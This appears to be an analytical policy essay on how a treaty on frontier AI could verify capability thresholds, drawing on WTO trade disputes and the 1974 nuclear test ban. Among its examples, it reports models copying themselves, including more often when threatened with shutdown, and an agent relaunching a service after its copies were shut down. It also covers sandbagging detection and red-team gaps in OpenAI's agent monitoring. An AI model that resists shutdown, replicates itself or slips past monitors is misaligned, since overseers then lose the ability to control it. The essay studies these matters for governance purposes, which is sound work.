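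Testers can add harder tasks, but this may change the scale. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One required models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but someone has to judge the answers, and a party to the treaty could dispute those judgments too.

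The choice of tasks can also change how capable a model appears. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Why two Chinese laboratories disagreed

Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory disagree over self-replication, but they observed much the same behaviour, Fudan in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) and the Shanghai laboratory in 2025. Their disagreement therefore does not seem to come from a failure of measurement.

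| | Fudan, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Replicate yourself" | Keep an overloaded online service running |
| Attempts per model | 10 | 10 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | Copied itself in 9 | Copied itself in 10 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | Copied itself in 5 | Copied itself in 7 |
| Red line | One live, separate copy | Unauthorised copying that causes widespread disruption |
| Verdict | Both models crossed it | Neither model crossed it |

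The copying rates were higher in Shanghai, although with ten attempts per model the differences could easily be due to chance. The verdicts differed because the laboratories had defined the red line differently. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledged that its small test environment could not show whether a model would cause widespread disruption, and wanted experts to make that judgement, so nothing a model did in the experiment could have put it over the laboratory's red line.

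The laboratory also had an early-warning score, which Qwen2.5 72B failed. The score combines how often a model copies itself, how many copies it makes, and whether it makes more than it needs. Two Claude models copied themselves in every attempt but never made an unnecessary copy. With the laboratory's weights, such a model cannot score below 0.5, and the warning applies only below 0.4. The score is a reasonable measure of whether copying becomes uncontrolled, but it would be a poor trigger for a duty that depended on the ability to copy.

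The tests also differed in their instructions and tools. Fudan told its models to copy themselves and left them to work out how. Shanghai's instruction never mentioned copying, but its models had an operating manual and standard tools for launching more copies of a service. Shanghai's test was harder because the model had to decide to copy itself, but easier because the tools handled much of the copying. Llama 3.3 70B made more progress than Llama 3.1 70B in Fudan's follow-up study, yet it never copied itself in Shanghai's test.

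Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in nine of ten attempts in Shanghai's standard test, but in only two when the researchers told it not to use the system's resources. When they threatened it with shutdown, it copied itself in three. The laboratory suggests that pressure made the model more willing to break the rule, but one extra attempt is weak evidence for that. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later version of the report, looks at this kind of pressure more closely and describes an agent that launched a new service after an outside process kept shutting down its existing copies.

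Fudan's question is more useful for a duty to secure a model's weights, since a thief can supply the instruction that Shanghai left out. A duty meant to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control would also need evidence of what the model does without being asked.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a fairly good sandbagging detector would produce many false accusations. Suppose it catches 70 percent of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones. If inspectors use it on 1,000 models, 100 of which are sandbagging, it flags 70 of those and 90 of the 900 honest models. Only 70 of the 160 flags, or about 44 percent, are correct. That share depends heavily on how common sandbagging is.

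| Models that sandbag | Alarms that are right | Unflagged models that sandbag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 44% | 4% |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

Nobody knows which of these rows is closest to the truth, and the detector's error rates would be uncertain too. An alarm should therefore lead to more testing rather than count as proof that a developer or state has broken the treaty.

Inspectors could require two detectors to agree. If the detectors' errors were independent, both would flag 49 of the 100 sandbagging models and only nine of the honest ones, so about 84 percent of the models flagged by both would be sandbagging. But inspectors would miss more than half of the sandbagging models, and the detectors' errors would probably overlap. In the auditing game, the honest models' odd habits misled the blue team both when it read their answers and when it examined their internal activity.

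If training on a few examples works as well on other models as it did in that study, it may be simpler to train every model this way before the final test. The inspectors would then need a detector only to decide whether anyone deserved a penalty.

### Calibrating the nuclear test limit

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over a quantity that neither could observe directly. Their 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* describes detecting and identifying such explosions as easy, but estimating their yields as "remarkably contentious".

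The same explosion produces stronger seismic signals in some places than in others. American seismologists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where the rock deep below the site absorbs more of the energy than the rock below the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. If a tenfold increase in yield raises the seismic magnitude by 0.75, and the geology in Kazakhstan adds 0.3, then a formula based on the Nevada tests would overestimate Soviet yields there by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A permitted test of 100 kilotons would look like a violation of 250 kilotons. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that errors of this kind had led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating.

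Others doubted that seismology was accurate enough and favoured measuring the shock wave close to the explosion. *Test ban compliance* discusses the American version of this method, called CORRTEX. CORRTEX required access to the test site, which the original treaty had not provided for.

In August and September 1988, the two governments each measured an explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. Seismologists could now check their formulas against an on-site measurement. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) reports recordings from four seismic stations within 750 kilometres. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) gives a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, based on seismic data and calibration curves worked out beforehand.

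The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, including on-site measurements, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after they had signed it. Much of this was due to better relations between them. But the experiment had also let each side try its instruments on the other's territory and given them a shared measurement on which to base their arguments.

AI testers could do something comparable with models whose abilities are already known. A neutral team could train several models to hide particular skills, as the red team did, and ask each country's testers to measure them. Any team that consistently reported low scores would be easy to spot. Fudan and Shanghai could begin more simply by running each other's tests on the same open models.

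Calibration would be harder to maintain for AI because models change every few months, whereas the geology of Kazakhstan stayed the same from one explosion to the next. The incentive to correct errors is also weaker. The seismic error made the Soviet Union look guilty, so it had good reason to want a correction. Errors in capability tests will more often make a dangerous model look safe, and neither its developer nor the host government will be eager to report them.

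### Choosing the method in advance

Drafters can remove some of these problems by specifying how hard testers must try. A treaty could set minimums for specialist time, computing power, attempts at each task, and the number of correct examples on which testers must train the model. Scores from different countries would then be easier to compare. Testers should be free to exceed these minimums, because a developer that knew they would stop after sixteen examples could prepare for that. Their tools should also be at least as good as the ones the developer uses for its own work, or the required effort will soon be out of date.

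Using several test teams would help if the treaty combined their results sensibly. Suppose each team has a 60 percent chance of drawing out a dangerous capability that a model really has. If one success among three independent teams is enough for a finding, the chance of discovering the capability rises to about 94 percent. But if each team also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly reporting a capability, perhaps because it missed some cheating, the chance of at least one false report rises to 27 percent. Averaging the results would reduce the effect of a false report, but it would also let a weak team's failure offset a good team's success. A better rule might be to ask a second team to reproduce any success, using the first team's notes. That should be much easier than discovering the capability from scratch, and the second team would probably be unable to reproduce a false result.

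The treaty also needs the kind of buffer Karnofsky suggests. Suppose the danger begins when a model can do tasks that take people 40 hours, and the duty begins at 10. If the abilities of the leading models keep doubling every 89 days, the parties will have about six months between the two. But measurement uncertainty could use up this fourfold buffer, since the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate. The same multiple also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

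A treaty could deal with the uncertainty by starting the duty when the upper end of the interval reaches the trigger. Imprecise tests would then bring the duty forward, so developers would have a reason to pay for better ones. If the lower end had to reach the trigger, developers would benefit from keeping the tests imprecise. The drawback of using the upper end is that some harmless models would come under the duty until better tests cleared them. That seems acceptable if the duty is to improve security, but less so if it is to stop training.

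A buffer would also make close calls matter less. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had probably crossed it already, after reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. If a treaty had set the trigger at a 50 percent increase in pace, the duty would have applied whether Anthropic or Cotra was right.

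## Who must prove what, and what silence costs

Anthropic held most of the evidence on whether it had crossed its threshold for faster AI research, and it decided how much of that evidence METR could publish. Trade officials have long dealt with parties in this position. In a dumping investigation, the exporter has the best records of what it charged its customers at home, and an honest answer may cost it money. Trade law therefore sets out what officials may conclude when an exporter does not answer.

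### Deciding on the facts available

Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement (formally the *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI* of the GATT) lets the investigating authority decide on the "facts available" when a firm refuses access to necessary information, fails to supply it within a reasonable period, or significantly impedes the investigation. Those facts can include the allegations of the domestic companies that asked for the investigation.

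Annex II of the Agreement limits this power. The authority must say in detail what it needs and warn the firm of the consequences of not replying. It should take account of information that is timely, usable and verifiable. Even imperfect information counts if the firm acted "to the best of its ability". An authority that rejects evidence must give its reasons and let the firm respond. It must also be careful with second-hand information and check it against independent sources where practicable. But under the annex, a firm that withholds information may end up worse off than if it had cooperated. The WTO publishes an index of how tribunals have interpreted each of these requirements.

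*US – Hot-Rolled Steel* (2001) shows how the limits work. Two Japanese steelmakers, Nippon Steel and NKK, sold some of their steel by theoretical weight, which they calculated from its dimensions. The US Commerce Department asked for factors to convert this to actual weight. Both firms first said they could not provide the factors, then submitted them after the questionnaire deadline, and the department rejected them as late. The Appellate Body held that officials may set deadlines but must consider whether a late answer still came within a reasonable period. That depends on how late it was, how hard the information was to produce, and whether officials could still verify and use it without delaying the investigation.

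The department wanted a third firm, Kawasaki Steel, to supply resale prices from California Steel Industries, an American company that Kawasaki half owned. California Steel, which was one of the companies that had asked for the investigation, refused to provide the prices. The department still held this against Kawasaki. The Appellate Body ruled that officials may expect a great deal of effort from a firm but not the impossible, and called cooperation a "two-way process". The department then recalculated Kawasaki's duty, which fell from about 67 percent to about 40 percent.

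Officials also have to request evidence clearly. In *Argentina – Ceramic Tiles* (2001), Argentina had set aside much of the price data from Italian exporters and later argued that they had not supplied enough supporting documents. The panel replied that an authority could not penalise exporters for omitting documents it had not clearly requested. Howse and Neven, writing about that dispute, warn that people who disagree about substance often turn to procedure, which does not settle the disagreement. Similarly, careful rules on requesting test results would not settle what counts as a dangerous capability.

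### Why silence leads to high duties

Exporting countries complain that authorities use the facts-available rule to set high duties. Questionnaires are long, so officials who want to help a domestic industry can usually find something missing. Since 2015, US law has allowed the Commerce Department to choose the highest rate available to it when a firm has not cooperated, without estimating what the firm's margin would have been if it had cooperated.

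In 2014, in a dispute over Indian steel, the Appellate Body held that the chosen facts must reasonably replace the missing information and must not be used as punishment. In 2021 a panel ruled largely for South Korea in a dispute over American use of the rule, and the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

The complaint is fair, but a neutral guess would reward high-margin firms for staying silent. Suppose dumping margins in an industry are spread evenly between 0 and 40 percent, and officials assign 20 percent to every firm that does not answer. Every firm above 20 will then stay silent. Those firms average 30, so officials should assign 30 instead. Firms between 20 and 30 then have a reason to answer, leaving only those above 30, and officials should raise the figure to 35. If this continues, the margin assigned to silent firms approaches 40 percent.

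Economists call this unravelling. It can justify drawing a harsh inference from silence, even when the aim isn't to punish, but only if firms know their own margins and can report them cheaply. A small exporter may be silent because it can't afford the accountants, and a high duty would then be a mistake.

### When a state withholds evidence

In a WTO dispute, the member making a claim must first present enough evidence to raise a presumption that it is right. The other side then has to rebut that presumption. This works badly when the other side holds the evidence that the member making the claim needs.

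In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil argued that Canada was subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada for details of its export credit agency's financing of a sale to an American airline. Canada refused, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and that Brazil had not yet made a case for it to answer. The panel did not draw an adverse inference (a finding against a party because it withheld evidence), and Brazil lost on that point.

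The Appellate Body rejected Canada's reasoning. It held that members have a duty to answer a panel's questions, and that a panel may ask them before the complaining side has established a presumption. A panel may also infer that the missing information would have hurt the party withholding it, as long as the inference follows logically from the other facts. The Appellate Body said that it "might well have concluded" this about Canada, but it let the result stand because the panel had the discretion to decide whether to draw the inference. Canada therefore suffered no consequence in that case for withholding the documents, even though it had breached its duty to answer.

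An AI treaty should settle this in its text rather than leave it to a tribunal's discretion. It could specify which records and tests inspectors may demand, how long a developer has to provide them, and what inspectors will assume if the developer doesn't. They should make assumptions only about what the missing evidence would have shown. If a developer submits test scores for its released model but refuses to submit them for a stronger internal one, inspectors can reasonably assume that the internal model would score at least as high, but not that it has every dangerous capability listed in the treaty.

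The limits in Annex II would matter here too, because rivals could try to trigger a duty by demanding records that no developer keeps, much as an authority can ask an exporter for prices the exporter can't obtain.

### How well states report on themselves

The agricultural safeguard gives some idea of how reliably states report on themselves. According to the United States, 33 members owed 330 annual reports over a decade. Only a tenth arrived on time, 30 percent were up to six months late, 46 percent were later than that, and 14 percent had not arrived by the time of the study. Ten members missed at least one year, and Eswatini and Venezuela submitted no reports at all.

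Some of the missing reports would have mattered. Barbados, a heavy user of the safeguard, filed no annual report for five of the ten years. The Philippines disclosed in March 2016 that it had restricted imports of some chicken products for most of the previous year. It should have notified members within ten days of starting, but the United States knew of no such notice.

Small trade ministries and a lack of consequences probably explain these figures better than concealment does, because the Agreement on Agriculture permits the extra duties. But an AI treaty that relied on self-reporting would also have many unfiled reports, and nobody would know which omissions were innocent. One remedy is to apply the treaty's obligation to any large developer whose report is overdue until the report arrives. A state with nothing to declare could end the obligation by sending a short letter and the test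 results.

### Restricting until someone rules the danger out

A treaty can restrict a model when tests show that it has a dangerous capability, or restrict it unless tests rule the capability out. This choice determines who bears the consequences when test results are unclear.

Anthropic followed the second rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed its weapons threshold, but it added the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored an average of 63 percent with the model's help, about 2.5 times the 25 percent average for people with only the internet. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 a significant risk, but it judged the result too close to the limit.

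This precaution caused fairly little disruption. Anthropic tightened security around the weights and added filters aimed at a narrow class of weapons questions, but most customers could use the model as before. Given the same evidence, a company would be much less willing to delay a release or stop training.

The table shows the possible consequences of each rule for 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The weak test gives a clear positive for 40 percent of dangerous models and an unclear result for 50 percent. For harmless models, the figures are 5 and 45 percent. The better test gives a clear positive for 80 percent of dangerous models and an unclear result for 15 percent. For harmless models, the figures are 2 and 13 percent. The remaining models in each group get a clear negative.

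| Test | Rule | Dangerous models restricted | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | When shown | 40 | 45 |
| Weak | Unless ruled out | 90 | 450 |
| Better | When shown | 80 | 18 |
| Better | Unless ruled out | 95 | 135 |

With the weak test, the second rule restricts 50 more dangerous models and 405 more harmless ones, or about eight harmless models for each dangerous one. That trade-off would be worthwhile if the duty were to secure the weights. But if the duty were to stop training, training would stop on half of all harmless models, and political support for the treaty might not last long.

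The rule also needs a standard for "ruled out". Karnofsky doubted that anyone could ever rule out a tripwire capability entirely, so a literal version of the rule would permanently restrict every advanced model. As tests become too easy, developers may also turn to weaker evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

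In its original review, METR (2026) objected to the size and framing of the survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a small example of silence being treated as evidence of safety. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report. It accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

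A treaty has to specify what happens when the conclusion of a developer's report looks right but the evidence does not establish it. If developers bear the burden of proof, the report should fail, though it would make sense to give the developer a few weeks to improve it first.

A company can also abandon a voluntary precautionary rule. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

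### What outside reviewers could conclude

Two METR reviews from October 2026 show how much a review's findings depend on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

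The other review looked at how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks studying the system as it stood on 21 July. They found several vulnerabilities and wrote a 61-page private report. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026).

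Even with that much access, they could only estimate coverage. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives their estimate as 75 to 94 percent of agent traffic through one of OpenAI's main interfaces, counting only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. This was the share that OpenAI intended to monitor, and some of it could still have escaped. METR also thought that about 10 percent of the eligible traffic from internal coding agents had probably gone unmonitored between May and July, but OpenAI had not logged the data needed to be sure. In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1 percent of its coding-agent traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. That figure was not necessarily wrong, because it covered a different period and may have measured something different. Inspectors cannot recover data that was never logged, so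 a treaty should require developers to keep the records that inspectors will need.

In November, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report, on the automation of research, with much fuller access. The three reviews had quite different terms:

| Subject | What the reviewers saw | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
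| OpenAI, monitoring | Code, monitor settings, internal documents, interviews with about a dozen staff | OpenAI could redact whatever it judged confidential |
| Anthropic, automated research | The private risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private version was less certain. The central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible.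 METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

Anthropic may have had good reason to keep the figures private, but it could have disclosed the doubt about them without revealing a trade secret. A treaty should forbid a public version from expressing more confidence than the private one.

### Models that never leave the company

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it and governments know it exists. A model that stays inside the company has no customers to report odd behaviour and no launch date by which anyone expects test results, but the company may be using it to build its next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered an internal model, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

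The facts-available rule helps little here. Officials investigating dumping know that the steel arrived, and the panel in the Canadian case knew which aircraft sale it was asking about. But an inspector can't draw an inference from missing test results for a model that nobody has mentioned. Even researchers inside OpenAI could not determine how many agents were running on its internal research service.

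Existing rules often leave these models out. Bello notes that China's final 2023 rules on generative AI exempted unreleased systems, which the draft had covered. Calvin complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its scaling policy contains nothing binding on internal use.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But they volunteered, and a company with something to hide could have declined. A treaty would need to require companies to declare every training run above a set amount of compute, and to test the resulting model before staff use it widely. Inspectors could then compare the declarations with chip purchases and electricity use. That might expose a large undeclared run, though probably not a modest one that improved an existing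 model. Failing to declare a model should carry a heavier penalty than failing to send its test results, because inspectors can't ask about a model they don't know exists.

### Inspecting a model without taking it

Developers have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence could help malicious people and that other details, such as how the company trains its models, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to give a team from METR access much like an employee's and let the team publish its conclusions. But Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. A government would worry about that even more if those developers were in a rival country.

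Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on judgements that nobody else can examine. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and researchers can't develop standards from evidence they never see. The objection is stronger for loss of control than for a fixed set of laboratory tasks, where outsiders can assess the method without seeing each answer.

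Trade law handles confidential evidence by giving some people more access than others. A firm that gives an authority secret figures must normally provide a summary that the other parties can read, or explain why the figures can't be summarized. In American dumping cases, outside lawyers can study a competitor's figures under a protective order that forbids them to share the figures with their clients. An AI treaty could similarly let inspectors see the full results, give the other governments the methods and reasoning, and publish the finding.

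None of this requires a copy of the weights. Inspectors could work on the developer's premises and hardware, bring their own test questions, and leave with only the scores and an agreed record. They could also do the brief training that Taylor and colleagues found useful for exposing hidden abilities, then watch the developer delete the altered model. Some risk would remain, since inspectors would remember what they learned, and a spy among them could look for weaknesses in the building's security. A developer should therefore be able to object to a particular inspector, but not to inspection itself.

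The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state shield sensitive equipment from inspectors, but the state must make every reasonable effort to answer their concern in another way. Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, a state could withhold a developer's training code if it let inspectors test the finished model. If it refused both, the treaty could treat the model as over the threshold and require the state to secure the model's weights. The state would struggle to call this excessive after arguing that the model was too sensitive to inspect.

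## Who decides that the trigger has fired

If a state refuses inspectors both the model and the records, somebody still has to declare that the model counts as over the threshold. Trade agreements have variously left such decisions to the party itself, a national authority whose reasoning a panel can review, an outside technical organisation, or a standing committee. The choice affects how quickly a finding comes, how well the decision-maker understands the evidence, how easily others can pressure the decision-maker, and whether the losing side accepts the result. Acceptance matters most when the losing side is the United States or China.

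### When the party judges for itself

Article XXI of the GATT lets a government break its trade promises by taking any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. But the action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Article XXI is self-judging if the government alone decides whether these conditions hold. The words "it considers" clearly give the government some discretion, but how much is disputed. They might cover only what the government's security requires, so that a panel decides whether there is an emergency. Or they might cover everything that follows them in the clause, including whether there is an emergency.

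The United States argues that the government invoking the exception decides for itself whether there is an emergency. It reads the clause as one continuous description of the actions a government may take, so "it considers" applies to all of it. A panel could then only record that a member had invoked the exception. The main reply is that the list of permitted situations would then restrict nothing, and the drafters need not have written it.

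For decades, governments avoided settling who decides whether a trigger has fired. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports, arguing that it would need its own footwear industry in a crisis. Other GATT members were sceptical, but none obtained a ruling, and Sweden dropped most of the restrictions two years later.

The first ruling came in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine complained that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory on their way to Central Asia. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel therefore could not review the measures. The panel disagreed, holding that whether an emergency existed was a question of fact for it to decide. Russia could define its own essential security interests as long as it did so in good faith. It could also decide what was necessary to protect them, provided the measures were at least plausible for that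 purpose.

*If I were an Appellate Body. Post 1*, on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, sets out the panel's definition of an emergency, which covers armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", and general instability in or around a state. The panel readily found that an emergency existed because the conflict was publicly known, it involved both Russia and Ukraine, and other members had imposed sanctions on Russia. Russia therefore won the case even though the panel rejected its argument about who decides, and Ukraine did not appeal.

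The panel also expected a government to explain itself more fully the further its situation was from actual war. In 2020 another panel found that Saudi Arabia had failed the plausibility test on one point. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia, which had cut relations with Qatar, could stop a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it could not see how declining to prosecute a pirate service that was stealing the broadcaster's programmes protected Saudi security.

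### The rulings against the United States

In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States in two sets of disputes. In one set, China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The panel found that worldwide excess steelmaking capacity, however worrying, was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations.

The second dispute arose when the United States required goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China", after China imposed a national security law there in 2020. The panel held that an emergency had to be a situation of "utmost gravity", amounting to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. President Trump had declared a national emergency over Hong Kong, and several other governments had expressed concern. But Hong Kong still took part in 24 international organisations separately from China, kept some bilateral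 agreements with the United States, and faced no American sanctions on its goods under the law Congress had passed in response to the security law.

*If I were an Appellate Body. Post 1* objects that the ruling treats cooperation as evidence against the government that invokes the exception. The United States might have had a better case if it had cut more ties, so the ruling would amount to telling a government that it "did not do enough to fracture international relations". The post favors the test used in the Russian case, which is whether a serious situation gave rise to real security interests and whether the measure plausibly served them.

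The objection is a good one, although the panel's test has the advantage that outsiders can check whether relations have broken down. An AI treaty could have the same flaw if it released a state from its duties whenever cooperation with a rival collapsed, because either state could then free itself by starting a quarrel.

The drafting history also makes the panel's strictness questionable. In 1946, American officials proposed an exception for war or an "imminent threat of war". According to the post, the US defence departments thought this too restrictive and feared that invoking it would look like an act of war. The phrase became "international emergency", and then the present wording, because some American officials worried that "international emergency" might cover economic emergencies. The drafters wanted to let governments act before a war began without excusing ordinary economic trouble.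 This supports the result in the steel case better than it supports the requirement of a breakdown in relations.

The United States rejected both rulings and in January 2023 appealed them to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so neither ruling became binding. In 2025 it raised the steel and aluminium tariffs to 50 percent on the same national security grounds. That December, in a paper on WTO reform, it repeated its position that each member judges its essential security for itself.

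### Self-judging in an AI treaty

A self-judging trigger would be even weaker in an AI treaty. A government that invokes Article XXI has to do something visible, such as raising a tariff, and other members can then demand its reasons. If an AI duty began "when a party considers that a model has crossed the threshold", a government could avoid it by never considering the question, leaving no decision to review. The treaty should therefore require each state to issue a finding, by a fixed date, on whether each model above a set amount of compute has crossed the threshold.

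An AI treaty could borrow the Russian panel's approach to explanation. A state whose model scored far below the threshold might need to provide only the results. If the score was close to the threshold, the state would have to explain why it was confident that better elicitation would not change the finding.

A general security exception would be just as harmful, because a government can describe almost any duty on frontier AI as a security matter. Article XXI also lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If an AI treaty copied that wording, governments could use it to refuse most inspections.

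Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. However, it must give the other parties three months' notice and describe the events, and it cannot escape one duty without leaving the whole treaty.

### A national authority with outside review

Safeguard and dumping cases begin with a national authority, such as the ITC in the United States, and reach a panel only if another member complains. The authority can often decide within months, and domestic firms will usually give it their records. The standard of review determines how wrong the authority's decision must be before a panel can overturn it.

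WTO panels generally have to make "an objective assessment" of the matter. The Appellate Body took this to mean that panels should neither redo an authority's work nor simply accept it. The Anti-Dumping Agreement requires panels to defer more to authorities, largely because American negotiators pressed for it. If an authority has established the facts properly and evaluated them fairly, a panel must let its conclusion stand even if the panel would have reached a different one. Where the Agreement has more than one permissible meaning, the authority may rely on any of them.

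That second rule might have protected zeroing, which the Agreement never mentions. In 2007 a panel hearing a Mexican complaint about stainless steel accepted that the United States could use zeroing in its annual reviews. The Appellate Body reversed it the following year. Both applied the same standard of review to the same words, but only the panel thought those words permitted the American reading. Instructions to defer therefore have little effect if the reviewer rarely finds a text ambiguous.

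How much a reviewer defers to the host state's authority could decide many AI cases. Suppose the evidence suggests a 70 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold, but the authority finds that it has not. A reviewer who weighs the evidence afresh would overturn that finding, but one who intervenes only when the authority is at least 90 percent likely to be wrong would let it stand, and the duty would not begin.

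Reviewers under an AI treaty should therefore look closely at a government's finding that the trigger has not fired, and defer more to a finding that it has. A government seldom has much reason to impose an expensive duty on its own leading company without good evidence.

It might have other reasons, though. War on the Rocks describes a 2026 order by which the US government effectively banned two of Anthropic's most capable models worldwide. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and the order came within about a day of Amazon's chief executive telling the treasury secretary. It was unclear whether anyone else had checked the claim, and Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could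 be used.

The government may have been right about the danger, but other states would have no way to tell. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing regime in which US officials use export controls to decide which models the public can have, which only approved users can have, and which nobody can have. A treaty could use such an authority, since it can act quickly and obtain technical evidence. The treaty would have to require the authority to publish its reasons and give the developer a right of appeal, with urgent security measures staying in force during the appeal.

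Trade law also limits the evidence a reviewer may consider. In 2001, in a dispute over American limits on cotton yarn from Pakistan, the Appellate Body held that a panel should not have used data that did not exist when the United States made its decision. This is fair to officials who did careful work with the information they had. But an AI model may look harmless in March and turn out to be dangerous in June, when someone tests it with better tools. A reviewer should be able to use the June results to activate the obligation, but not to punish the state for an honest finding in March.

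### How the IMF judged India's reserves

A government that is running short of foreign currency may restrict imports under the GATT's balance-of-payments rules. Trade officials are not well placed to judge whether there is a shortage, so Article XV:2 brings in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors countries' finances and lends to those in difficulty. WTO members dealing with such a case must consult the IMF and accept its factual findings on reserves, foreign exchange and the balance of payments. In final decisions under the main balance-of-payments rules, they must also accept the IMF's determination of what counts as a serious decline in reserves or a very low level of them.

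India was using these rules to restrict imports of 2,714 products when the United States complained in 1997. The panel sent questions to the IMF, which replied that India had $25.1 billion in reserves that November and that $16 billion would have been adequate. In *India – Quantitative Restrictions* (1999), the panel concluded that India no longer met the conditions for restricting imports.

India appealed, arguing that the panel had in effect handed its judicial role to the IMF. The Appellate Body rejected this because, although the panel had given the IMF's views considerable weight, it had also assessed them critically and considered other evidence. The case shows a tribunal relying on a technical organisation, but it doesn't establish that the tribunal had to, because the panel left open how far Article XV:2 binds a panel, as opposed to the members acting together.

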